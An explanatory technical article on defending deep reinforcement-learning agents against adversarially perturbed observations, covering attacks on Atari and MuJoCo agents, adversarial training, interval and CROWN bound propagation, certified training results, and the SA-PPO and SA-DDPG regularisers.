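# Training reinforcement-learning agents against perturbed observations with convex relaxation and worst-case losses

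## Agents that act on perturbed observations

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act from numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and a small change to a network's input can greatly change its output. Anyone who can tamper with the agent's observations can therefore make it act badly without changing its environment, and a faulty sensor can do the same by accident. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) changed the pixels of four Atari games by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little to survive conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. In many cases the agents' scores fell by half or more. In one Pong example, the agent chose a good move when shown the true frame, but missed the ball and lost the point when the frame was perturbed.

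One family of defences adapts guarantees first developed for image classifiers. These methods bound the network's output over every allowed change to the observation, then train the agent on those bounds. They usually compute the bounds by convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear units with convex constraints that contain them. SA-PPO and RADIAL, both from 2020, are the best-known examples. The most important measure of such an agent is how much reward it still collects when an attacker picks the most damaging perturbation at every step.

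### States, rewards and return

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent takes an action *a* in the current state *s* and receives a reward *r*. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

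The agent tries to get a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return from step *t* is $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Results tables usually give the undiscounted total over an episode (one complete game or run) instead, and "ordinary return" means that total without perturbations. The value V(*s*) of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy. The Q-value Q(*s*, *a*) is the return it can expect if it first takes action *a*.

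### How DQN and PPO learn

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns Q-values and has no separate policy. Its input is the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and it has one output per available action. The agent takes the action with the highest output, apart from occasional random moves during training. The algorithm learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate Q(*s*, *a*) and the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It draws past steps at random from a replay memory, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from in order. A later version added a target network, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a frozen copy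 of the weights that supplies the targets, so that they do not shift with every update.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. In the algorithm of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the agent plays for a while under its current policy, and a learned value function supplies an estimate of how well it should have done. The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the action at step *t* turned out than that estimate. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

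$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

with η around 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely than it was, a further increase earns nothing, which lets the algorithm reuse the same batch several times without wrecking the policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a cheap stand-in for an explicit constraint on how far the policy may move. It makes a large difference in practice: on seven simulated robot tasks Schulman and colleagues measured a normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

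PPO also suits tasks where an action is a list of real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Most experiments on such tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policy is usually Gaussian, meaning that the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution and the agent draws its action from that distribution. In the agents discussed here, the spread of the distribution does not depend on the state, so a perturbed observation shifts only the mean.

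### The perturbation set and worst-case return

Suppose a car plans its route from a GPS reading that may be a few metres off. The error changes the car's observed position but not its true one, so a route that passes close to a wall can end in a crash. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the perturbation set B(*s*), which contains all the observations that an attacker may show the agent when the true state is *s*. For the car, B(*s*) contains every position within the GPS's margin of error around the true position.

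In most experiments B(*s*) is a box, so the attacker may change every coordinate of the observation at once, each by at most the perturbation budget ε. In Atari the usual budget is 1/255 of the pixel range, which is one step of brightness in an 8-bit image, and an attacker who perturbs all four stacked frames controls 28,224 pixels. In MuJoCo the budget applies to normalised coordinates. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 for the walking robot Walker2d and 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid when they trained with PPO. For DDPG, a related method with a deterministic policy, they used budgets from 0.05 to 1.5 depending on the task, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing the task.

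Their formal model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP the set B and an adversary ν, which replaces each true state *s* by some ν(*s*) in B(*s*). The agent acts on ν(*s*), while the reward and the next state follow from *s* itself. For the analysis they assume an adversary that depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The worst-case return of a policy is then its expected return under the most harmful adversary:

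$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s) = \min_{\nu} \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s).$$

The worst-case score is the minimum over all allowed adversaries, so the score measured under any one attack can't be lower, aside from sampling error. A low score under attack therefore proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a high score doesn't rule out a more damaging attack.

Perturbed observations can defeat an agent even when it uses no neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1, solved exactly with a table of values rather than a network. Without interference, the agent walks straight to the target. When an adversary reports a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap, and its total reward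 falls without limit. A smoother network would not have helped, because the policy itself did not account for wrong observations.

Several other problems are also called robust reinforcement learning. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but the dynamics may differ from training, for example because the robot is heavier or the floor is more slippery. In the two-player version, an opponent takes its own actions, which change the true state. With perturbed actions, the agent observes the state correctly but performs a different action from the one it chose. The theory of partially observable MDPs covers random sensor noise with fixed probabilities, whereas an SA-MDP adversary picks the reading that lowers the agent's return the most. Good results on one of these problems are weak evidence about the others.

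### Why an agent differs from a classifier

An attack that makes an image classifier mislabel one picture does not affect the next picture, but an agent's action changes the next state and, through it, every later state. A single wrong action may do no harm, or it may make the agent fail the episode. Mnih and colleagues point out that feedback about an action may arrive only thousands of time steps later.

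Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked a Pong agent only when its value estimate was high, that is, when it was close to scoring. This perturbed about 120 frames per episode and did far more harm than perturbing every tenth frame regardless of that estimate, which perturbed about 125. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, add that an agent has a worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value, while a classifier has no equivalent worst label. They targeted the worst action directly because an attack that only displaces the best action may not push the agent towards the worst one.

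A changed action can also be harmless. Kos and Song noticed that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects, so swapping an action for its duplicate doesn't affect the reward. The share of actions that an attack changes can therefore overstate or understate the reward lost, which makes it a poor guide. Training is also harder. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who introduced RADIAL in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, mention that it is difficult to trace a reward back to the action that earned it and that there is no fixed training set. An agent gathers its own data, so a defence that alters its behaviour also alters the data it learns from.

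### Training on attacked episodes

Adversarial training was the natural first defence because it had worked for classifiers. It attacks the network during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. The early attacks were simple. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction that most increases the network's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of the same kind while staying inside the perturbation set.

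Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on FGSM frames and found that it then resisted FGSM, even at larger perturbation budgets than those used in training. They called the results preliminary. They also mapped which actions the network chose for inputs close to a given frame, and the map was at least as fragmented as before retraining. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQN agents on Pong and Breakout, perturbing each observation with a fixed probability. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents' scores dropped and then recovered; at 0.8 and 1.0, they did not recover within the experiment. When an attacker later perturbed every frame, the agents trained with perturbations did better than those trained without them, which scored very low. According to Zhang and colleagues (2020), the gain in Pong was from −21,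 the worst possible score, to about −5, out of a maximum of +21.

Pattanaik and colleagues also trained agents on attacked observations, but mainly to help them cope with changed masses and friction, and they tested the agents under those changes. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports complaints that adversarial training needs too much data, and describes a variant meant to need less, which was tested on the toy task CartPole.

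The early gains mostly disappeared under stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents with half of all frames under attack, then tested them with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. The agents scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway, the same as agents without a defence, and in Pong the training had also cut the ordinary return from 21 to about 10. The results were worse with PPO. An undefended Hopper agent earned about 3,170 without attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. Those figures fell to 174 and 42 after training with half the steps under attack, and to 6 and 4 after training with all steps under attack. These agents were baselines in a paper that proposed a rival method, and more careful tuning might have improved some of them. But the drop in ordinary return is too large to be explained by the choice of test attack.

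In 2021 Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons for the failure. First, the attacks used in training mostly followed the gradient of a value estimate and were weak, so training did not prepare the agents for stronger ones. Second, in Atari, where the vulnerability probably lies in the network, Zhang and colleagues judged it more effective to control directly how much the network's output can change than to add attacked frames to the replay memory.

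### RS-DQN

In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) tried to defend a DQN agent without spoiling its Q-values. Their system, RS-DQN, uses two networks. A Q-network learns in the standard way, and a student network learns to choose the action that the Q-network rates highest, a technique called distillation. The student plays the game and gathers the data, and any defence applies only to the student. Because the student classifies each frame by the action to take, methods from image classification can be used almost unchanged.

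They tried two defences. The first, adversarial training with PGD, worked much better here than on a plain DQN. In Boxing, a four-step PGD attack cut an undefended agent's score from 96 to −3, and the defended agent's from 93 to 70. The second was certified training, perhaps the first for a DQN agent, though later papers also credit work by Mirman and colleagues from 2018. An interval method computes lower and upper bounds for each unit in the student network, and the loss is lower when these bounds prove that no perturbation in the set can change the student's action. Between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, training shifted all the weight from the ordinary loss to this one, while the maximum perturbation grew from 0 to 1/255.

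Fischer and colleagues then used binary search to find the largest budget at which the agent's action provably stayed the same. The table gives averages over 15 games, with the provable budget in steps of pixel brightness.

| Game | Score, DQN | Score, certified RS-DQN | Provable budget, DQN | Provable budget, RS-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 0.000 | 2.028 |
| Bank Heist | 222.0 | 154.0 | 0.001 | 1.373 |
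| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 0.000 | 1.075 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 0.000 | 1.383 |
| Road Runner | 9,406.7 | 5,166.7 | 0.000 | 1.233 |

The RS-DQN paper describes the certified agents' scores as slightly lower than DQN's. That is fair for Freeway and Boxing, but the agent lost three quarters of its score in Pong and almost half in Road Runner. An average budget above 1 also does not show that every frame withstands a change of one brightness step. In Pong, where the average was 1.075, many frames may not. The paper reports no attacks on the certified agents, and the RS-DQN scores under attack that Zhang and colleagues later used for comparison come from the adversarially trained version. The method also needs a finite list of actions to serve as labels, so it was unclear how to apply it to a robot's continuous torques.

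### Three different aims

RS-DQN uses adversarial training to raise the agent's score against tested attacks, and interval training to certify its actions. An action is certified in a given state if there is a proof that no perturbation in the set changes it. The proof doesn't show that the action is good. An agent that pressed the same button in every state could be certified in all of them and still score badly. Each certificate also holds only for the state it was computed for, so interval training by itself gives no certificate on unseen data. For that reason, Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" for this kind of training.

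A certified return is a stronger claim than either because it is a proved lower bound on the reward an agent collects over a whole episode, whatever the attacker does within the budget. If every action in an episode is certified, no attacker within the budget could have changed the episode or its return. If even one action is not certified, the attacker may be able to steer the agent into states for which nobody has computed a bound.

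## Computing guaranteed bounds on a network's output

Certifying an action requires knowing how much the network's output can change over the whole set of perturbed observations. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which turn an input *z* into max(*z*, 0), and computing the exact answer for them is an NP-complete problem. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours for one input to a network with 300 neurons. Training an agent would require an answer for every observation in every batch.

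Methods that need less computation bound the worst case from only one side. A relaxation computes an upper bound on the true maximum. A gradient search finds one bad perturbation, which gives only a lower bound, so it cannot support a certificate as the relaxation can.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest relaxation is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, developed into a practical training method. It stores a lower and an upper value for every unit. At the input these are the true observation minus ε and plus ε. An affine layer computes *Wx* + *b*, and the rule for it is easiest to state with the centre μ and the radius *r* of each interval:

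$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |*W*| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. Take a unit that computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1, with *x*₁ in [0, 1] and *x*₂ in [2, 4]. The input centres are 0.5 and 3 and the radii 0.5 and 1, so the new centre is −1, the new radius is 2, and the unit's value lies in [−3, 1]. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to both ends, which gives [0, 1]. The same shortcut works for tanh and sigmoid.

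Each of these steps is exact for a single unit. The errors come from combining units. Consider a tiny network with one input *x* in [−1, 3] and two identical hidden units, whose output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The output is always 0. IBP assigns each hidden unit the interval [0, 3], with centre 1.5 and radius 1.5. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output interval has centre 0 and radius 3, and IBP's upper bound is 3. Reaching that bound would require the first unit to output 3 while the second outputs 0, which is impossible because both receive the same *x*. The intervals don't record this dependence, and in a deep network the error builds up from layer to layer.

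Gowal and colleagues remove part of this error at the last layer. Certifying an action requires a bound on the difference between two outputs, and bounding each output separately gives a looser bound than necessary. Suppose one action's value is 2*h* and another's is 1.9*h*, with the hidden unit *h* in [0, 3]. Separate intervals allow a difference of up to 6. Subtracting the two rows of weights first gives a difference of 0.1*h*, which is at most 0.3.

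### Two lines around each ReLU

A tighter relaxation starts by writing the worst case as an optimisation problem that maximises the output over all values of the inputs and units that satisfy the network's equations. The affine equations are easy to handle, but a ReLU equation is hard because it confines the unit's input and output to a bent line, which is not a convex set. Convex relaxation replaces this line with a convex region that contains it. The relaxed problem includes all the values the real network can produce and some it cannot, so its maximum may be higher than the true worst case but never lower.

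Suppose the unit's input *z* is known to lie in [*l*, *u*]. If *l* ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves *z* unchanged, and if *u* ≤ 0, it outputs 0, so neither case needs any approximation. If *l* < 0 < *u*, two straight lines enclose it:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the points (*l*, 0) and (*u*, *u*). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give much tighter bounds than others.

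### Propagating the lines backward

CROWN, the method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues, carries these lines from the output back to the input. Let the output be a weighted sum of ReLU units plus a constant. For an upper bound, CROWN replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is linear in the units' inputs *z*. These are affine functions of the layer below, so CROWN substitutes them and repeats the procedure until only the network's input *x* remains:

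$$y \;\le\; g^\top x + k .$$

If each coordinate of an observation *x*₀ can change by at most ε, the maximum of a linear function $g^\top x + k$ over the resulting box is $g^\top x_0 + k + \varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$, which can be computed without a search.

In the small example, *l* = −1 and *u* = 3, so the upper line is 0.75*x* + 0.75. The first unit has a positive weight and takes this line, while the second has a negative weight and takes α*x*. Together they give

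$$y \;\le\; (0.75 - \alpha)\,x + 0.75 .$$

With α = 1, the right-hand side is largest at *x* = −1, where it equals 1. With α = 0.75, the two slopes cancel and the bound is 0.75 for every *x*. With α = 0, the bound is 3, no better than IBP. The improvement comes from keeping *x* as a shared variable until the end, which lets the two units' contributions cancel. No α brings the bound down to the true value of 0, because at *x* = 0 the upper line is at 0.75 and the lower line is at 0.

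Fast-Lin, an earlier method, would use the slope of 0.75 because it always gives the two lines the same slope. CROWN can choose the lower line's slope separately for each unit. This does not help in this example, but it improved the certified bounds on trained networks by up to 26%. CROWN also handles tanh and sigmoid, and it bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

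### IBP plus a backward pass

The lines that bound a hidden unit depend on its lower and upper bounds, *l* and *u*, so these must be computed first. Running a backward pass for every hidden layer is accurate but slow. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that takes the hidden units' intervals from interval bound propagation (IBP) and runs the backward pass only from the final output. SA-PPO uses this method, under the name IBP+Backward, to bound how far the policy's action can move, because its regulariser limits that movement.

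Zhang and colleagues (2020) computed the bounds for SA-PPO with the software library auto_LiRPA rather than deriving them by hand. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) introduced the library, which extends CROWN to arbitrary computational graphs. The user supplies a function and a perturbation set, and the library returns an upper bound on the function's output over that set. The bound is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. The true worst case on the training observations cannot exceed the value the bound reaches.

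### Why a loose bound can still train a good network

On an ordinary network, IBP's bounds are often too loose to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues found that the bounds become useful when the network is trained on them. They added a second loss to the usual classification loss. This second loss is computed as if the correct class had the lowest score the bounds allow and every other class had the highest. Training can reduce it both by making the network more robust and by making the network easier to bound.

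The small example illustrates the second effect. Multiplying both output weights by a positive number *c* leaves the output at 0 for every *x* but changes the IBP bound to 3*c*. Gradient descent on the bound shrinks *c* towards 0, so the bound approaches the exact value of 0 without any change in the function.

Gowal and colleagues measured how tight the bounds had become by comparing IBP with a solver that needs far more computation but is exact if it has enough time. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, IBP failed to certify 8.21% of test images and the solver 8.05%. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96% at ε = 8/255. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where IBP failed on 55.88% and the solver on 49.98%.

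Networks often rely on large weights that partly cancel, and training with interval bound propagation (IBP) discourages these weights even where they are useful. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the older certified methods as over-regularised, with lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

In classifiers, training on tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training on IBP, according to Melis and colleagues. They cite an explanation by Jovanović and others that the tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise. Zhang and colleagues used linear relaxations for SA-PPO in 2020 because IBP training was then known to be unstable and hard to reproduce. Their schedule mixed IBP bounds with backward ones, so the two approaches differ less than this choice suggests. Later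 work on initialisation and regularisation has made pure IBP more stable.

### Raising the budget gradually

At ε = 0, the bounds equal the network's ordinary output, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. An untrained network's bounds at the full perturbation budget are too wide to guide training well. Gowal and colleagues therefore started training at ε = 0 and raised ε slowly, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. They also trained without the ε schedule and concluded that the schedule was necessary.

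A strong penalty from the first step could also push an agent towards ignoring its observations before it has learned the task, because ignoring them makes the bounds trivially tight. The schedules of Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk. SA-PPO raises ε linearly over the first three quarters of training and then holds it constant. SA-DQN, the version for DQN agents, trains for 1.5 million frames without any penalty, raises ε over the next 4 million, and uses the full ε for only the last half million.

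A schedule can also respond to training progress. For its image classifiers, *BernBRS* (2026) starts ε at a tenth of the target budget. After each epoch, it multiplies ε by 1.25 if the network is certifiably correct on at least 80% of a sample of images, and by 0.8 otherwise. The sample comes from the test set, so the final test score is not fully independent of training.

### What the bounds cost

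IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for an earlier convex relaxation by Wong and others. According to Zhang and colleagues, IBP+Backward takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass. Loss fusion, a technique from Xu and colleagues, reduces this to about three times by bounding the loss directly instead of each difference between outputs.

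The extra computation matters less for robot tasks than for Atari, because SA-PPO's policy network has only two hidden layers of 64 units and the simulator takes up most of the training time in many tasks. For Atari, training on one graphics card took roughly 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 hours for SA-DQN with gradient search, and 50 hours for SA-DQN with convex relaxation. Training with the guaranteed bound therefore took only about 25% longer than training with gradient search.

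### Searching for the worst case with gradients

Gradient search looks for one damaging observation instead of bounding the network's output over all allowed observations. In the DQN experiments, each of the *K* steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) moves every pixel by ε/*K*, so no pixel changes by more than ε in total.

For continuous actions, the search looks for the observation $\hat s$ that moves the policy's action furthest from its action at *s*. Plain PGD can't start from *s*, because the squared distance *R* has its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which adds random noise ξ to every step:

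$$\hat s^{\,k+1} = \operatorname{proj}\!\Big(\hat s^{\,k} + \delta_k \nabla R(\hat s^{\,k}) + \sqrt{2\delta_k/\beta_k}\;\xi\Big).$$

Here δ is the step size, β sets the amount of noise, and proj moves the result back into B(*s*) if it falls outside. PPO uses ten such steps and DDPG uses five.

A search for the worst perturbation, such as PGD, tests only actual perturbations, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can reduce this bound while the true maximum stays high at a perturbation the search missed. Gowal and colleagues give an example using an MNIST image of an eight. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no perturbation that changed the network's answer, but exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

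Attacks and verification can be combined to give upper and lower bounds on the share of images for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD at 2/255, and it classified 72.41% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Melis and colleagues report this as a certified accuracy of about 0, which is a rough estimate from ten images, and a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists. The resulting range is too wide to be informative. For a network trained partly on IBP bounds, accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.39% and certified accuracy was 65.08%, so the true share must lie between those two numbers.

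### Certified training of classifiers in 2026

The leading methods for classifiers now combine IBP with gradient search. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging point, then computes IBP bounds over a small box around it instead of the whole perturbation set. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD loss with a term that trains the network to match a PGD-trained teacher. CC-DIST also uses such a teacher but matches its internal features. These combined losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust, and a separate verifier must compute the certificates after training.

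The table, from Melis and colleagues, lists accuracy on unperturbed images followed by certified accuracy, both in per cent. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
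| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

At the two smaller budgets, the newer methods certify about eight or nine percentage points more images than IBP, except for SABR on TinyImageNet, which gains only about one point. At 8/255, the largest improvement in certified accuracy in the table is about half a point. The best result at that budget, 40.39%, comes from SortNet, an architecture whose output provably can't change by more than its input does.

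Even these differences may be partly due to tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) object to comparing methods at a single setting, because every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched each method's settings automatically and compared the full range of best trade-offs. The older methods improved considerably. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy over the best published results. At 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP each gave the best trade-off somewhere in the range, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbation budgets has stalled.

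They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the test set, which they followed in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier work. When they chose settings on separate validation images instead, every method got worse results on CIFAR-10. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high.

The newer losses helped classifiers most in a range of perturbation budgets that includes 1/255, the usual budget for Atari, so they could plausibly improve agents trained on pixels. But all of these experiments used labelled images, and Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of data.

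## Penalising changes in the agent's action: SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN

A classifier trains on images with correct labels, so its worst-case loss can measure how far a perturbation pushes it towards a wrong answer. An agent has no labels giving the right action in each state, so in 2020 Zhang and colleagues used the action it takes on the true observation as the reference. Their state-adversarial (SA) regulariser penalises the agent if a perturbation within the budget could move its action away from that reference. The motivation is a theorem showing that if perturbations can only slightly change the agent's action probabilities in every state, an attacker can reduce its return by only a limited amount.

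The training loss is the algorithm's ordinary loss plus κ*R*, where *R* is the penalty and κ is its weight. Without the ordinary loss, the agent could bring the penalty to 0 by ignoring its observations. PPO, DDPG and DQN represent actions differently, so each needs its own version of *R*.

### SA-PPO: the shift in the mean action

On robot tasks, a PPO agent draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(*s*) and covariance matrix Σ. The theorem measures changes in that distribution by total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities over actions drawn from the first distribution. KL divergence has a simple formula for normal distributions, and keeping it small also keeps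 the total variation distance small, because that distance is never more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

For two normal distributions over *k* action coordinates, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\ln\tfrac{|\Sigma_2|}{|\Sigma_1|} + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_2^{-1}\Sigma_1) - k + (\mu_2-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_2^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1)\Big].$$

In these agents Σ does not depend on the observation, so the two covariances are equal. The logarithm is then 0 and the trace is *k*, which cancels the −*k*. Only the last term remains. Taking the worst observation $\hat s$ for each state and adding up over the visited states gives the penalty:

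$$R_{\mathrm{PPO}} = \sum_{s}\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \tfrac12\,\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

Because Σ is diagonal, each action coordinate simply contributes its squared shift divided by twice its variance.

Suppose a robot has one joint, the mean torque on the true observation is 0.2, and the guaranteed bounds on the mean over B(*s*) are [0.1, 0.4]. The mean can then shift by at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½ × 0.2² / 0.5² = 0.08. The inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.2, and the exact distance for that shift is about 0.16. No perturbation in B(*s*) can therefore change the probability of any group of torques by more than about 16 percentage points.

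The penalty also depends on how noisy the policy is. With a standard deviation of 1, the same bounds give a penalty of 0.02. If an implementation backpropagates the penalty into Σ, training can lower the penalty by adding noise to the actions, without making the network less sensitive to its input.

### Finding the worst observation

Gradient ascent from the true observation cannot find the maximum in *R*, because the gradient there is zero. For one state, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the observation is

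$$J(\hat s)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

where *J* contains the derivatives of the mean action with respect to each coordinate of the observation. At $\hat s = s$ the last factor is zero however sensitive the network is, so the search would return a penalty of 0 for every policy.

Convex relaxation avoids the problem by computing an interval for each coordinate of the mean action instead of searching. The penalty uses the end of each interval that is further from μ(*s*). The resulting bound can exceed the true maximum even when every interval is exact. Suppose a robot has two joints like the one above, and the mean torque on each can shift by 0.2. The bound is the sum of the two joints' contributions, 0.16. If no single observation shifts both torques, the true maximum may be only 0.08.

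The other option is SGLD, whose random noise moves the search off *s*. From there, gradient steps usually move it further away. Suppose the observation has one coordinate, the mean torque changes by half as much as that coordinate, and the standard deviation is again 0.5. If the coordinate changes by δ, the penalty is δ²/2 and its gradient is δ. The gradient is 0 at *s*, but after a random step of 0.01 it is 0.01, pointing away from *s*.

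That first random step can also lead the search in the wrong direction. In the one-joint example, suppose the bounds are exact and raising the observation raises the torque. A search that starts by lowering the observation may end at a torque of 0.1 and find a penalty of 0.02, although the true penalty is 0.08.

### The SA-PPO training loop

SA-PPO changes one part of PPO, the loss for the policy network. Each round of training has four steps:

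1. The agent plays 2,048 steps under its current policy, using true observations.
2. The value network learns to predict the returns from those steps, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action.
3. For each visited state, the algorithm bounds the policy's mean action over B(*s*) at the current ε, or searches for the worst observation with SGLD, and computes the penalty.
4. The algorithm updates the policy network to reduce PPO's ordinary loss, which is its clipped objective with the sign reversed, plus κ times the penalty.

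The algorithm goes through the collected data ten times in batches of 64 steps. Every update changes the policy network, so the algorithm must recompute the bounds for each batch.

Walker2d and Hopper agents trained for 2 million steps, or 976 rounds, and Humanoid agents for 10 million steps, or 4,882 rounds. Zhang and colleagues tried six values of κ between 0.003 and 1. They kept the other settings that earlier work had chosen for ordinary PPO by grid search, so if those settings favour either method, it should be PPO. On Humanoid, however, the earlier settings gave PPO a return of only about 2,000, so they searched for new learning rates, which raised the PPO baseline's return to about 5,000.

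Unlike an adversarially trained agent, an SA-PPO agent acts on true observations throughout training, and perturbations affect its training only through the penalty. This may help explain why SA-PPO avoided the collapse in ordinary return that Zhang and colleagues saw in their adversarially trained PPO agents.

### SA-DDPG: the distance between two actions

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) uses two networks. The actor outputs a single action π(*s*), and the critic estimates the Q-value of that action. The actor learns to output actions with high estimated Q-values.

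Total variation distance is of little use for such a policy. It is 0 if two actions are identical and 1 if they differ at all, so a shift of one millionth counts as much as a full reversal. Zhang and colleagues therefore analysed an agent that adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every action. If a perturbation moves the action by a distance *d*, the total variation distance between the two noisy policies is

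$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1 \;\approx\; 0.4\,\frac{d}{\sigma},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation holds for small *d*. (Their own constant is twice as large because their derivation leaves out the factor of one half in the definition.) A smaller *d* always means a smaller total variation distance, so SA-DDPG penalises *d* itself:

$$R_{\mathrm{DDPG}} = \sum_{s}\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \lVert \pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\rVert_2 .$$

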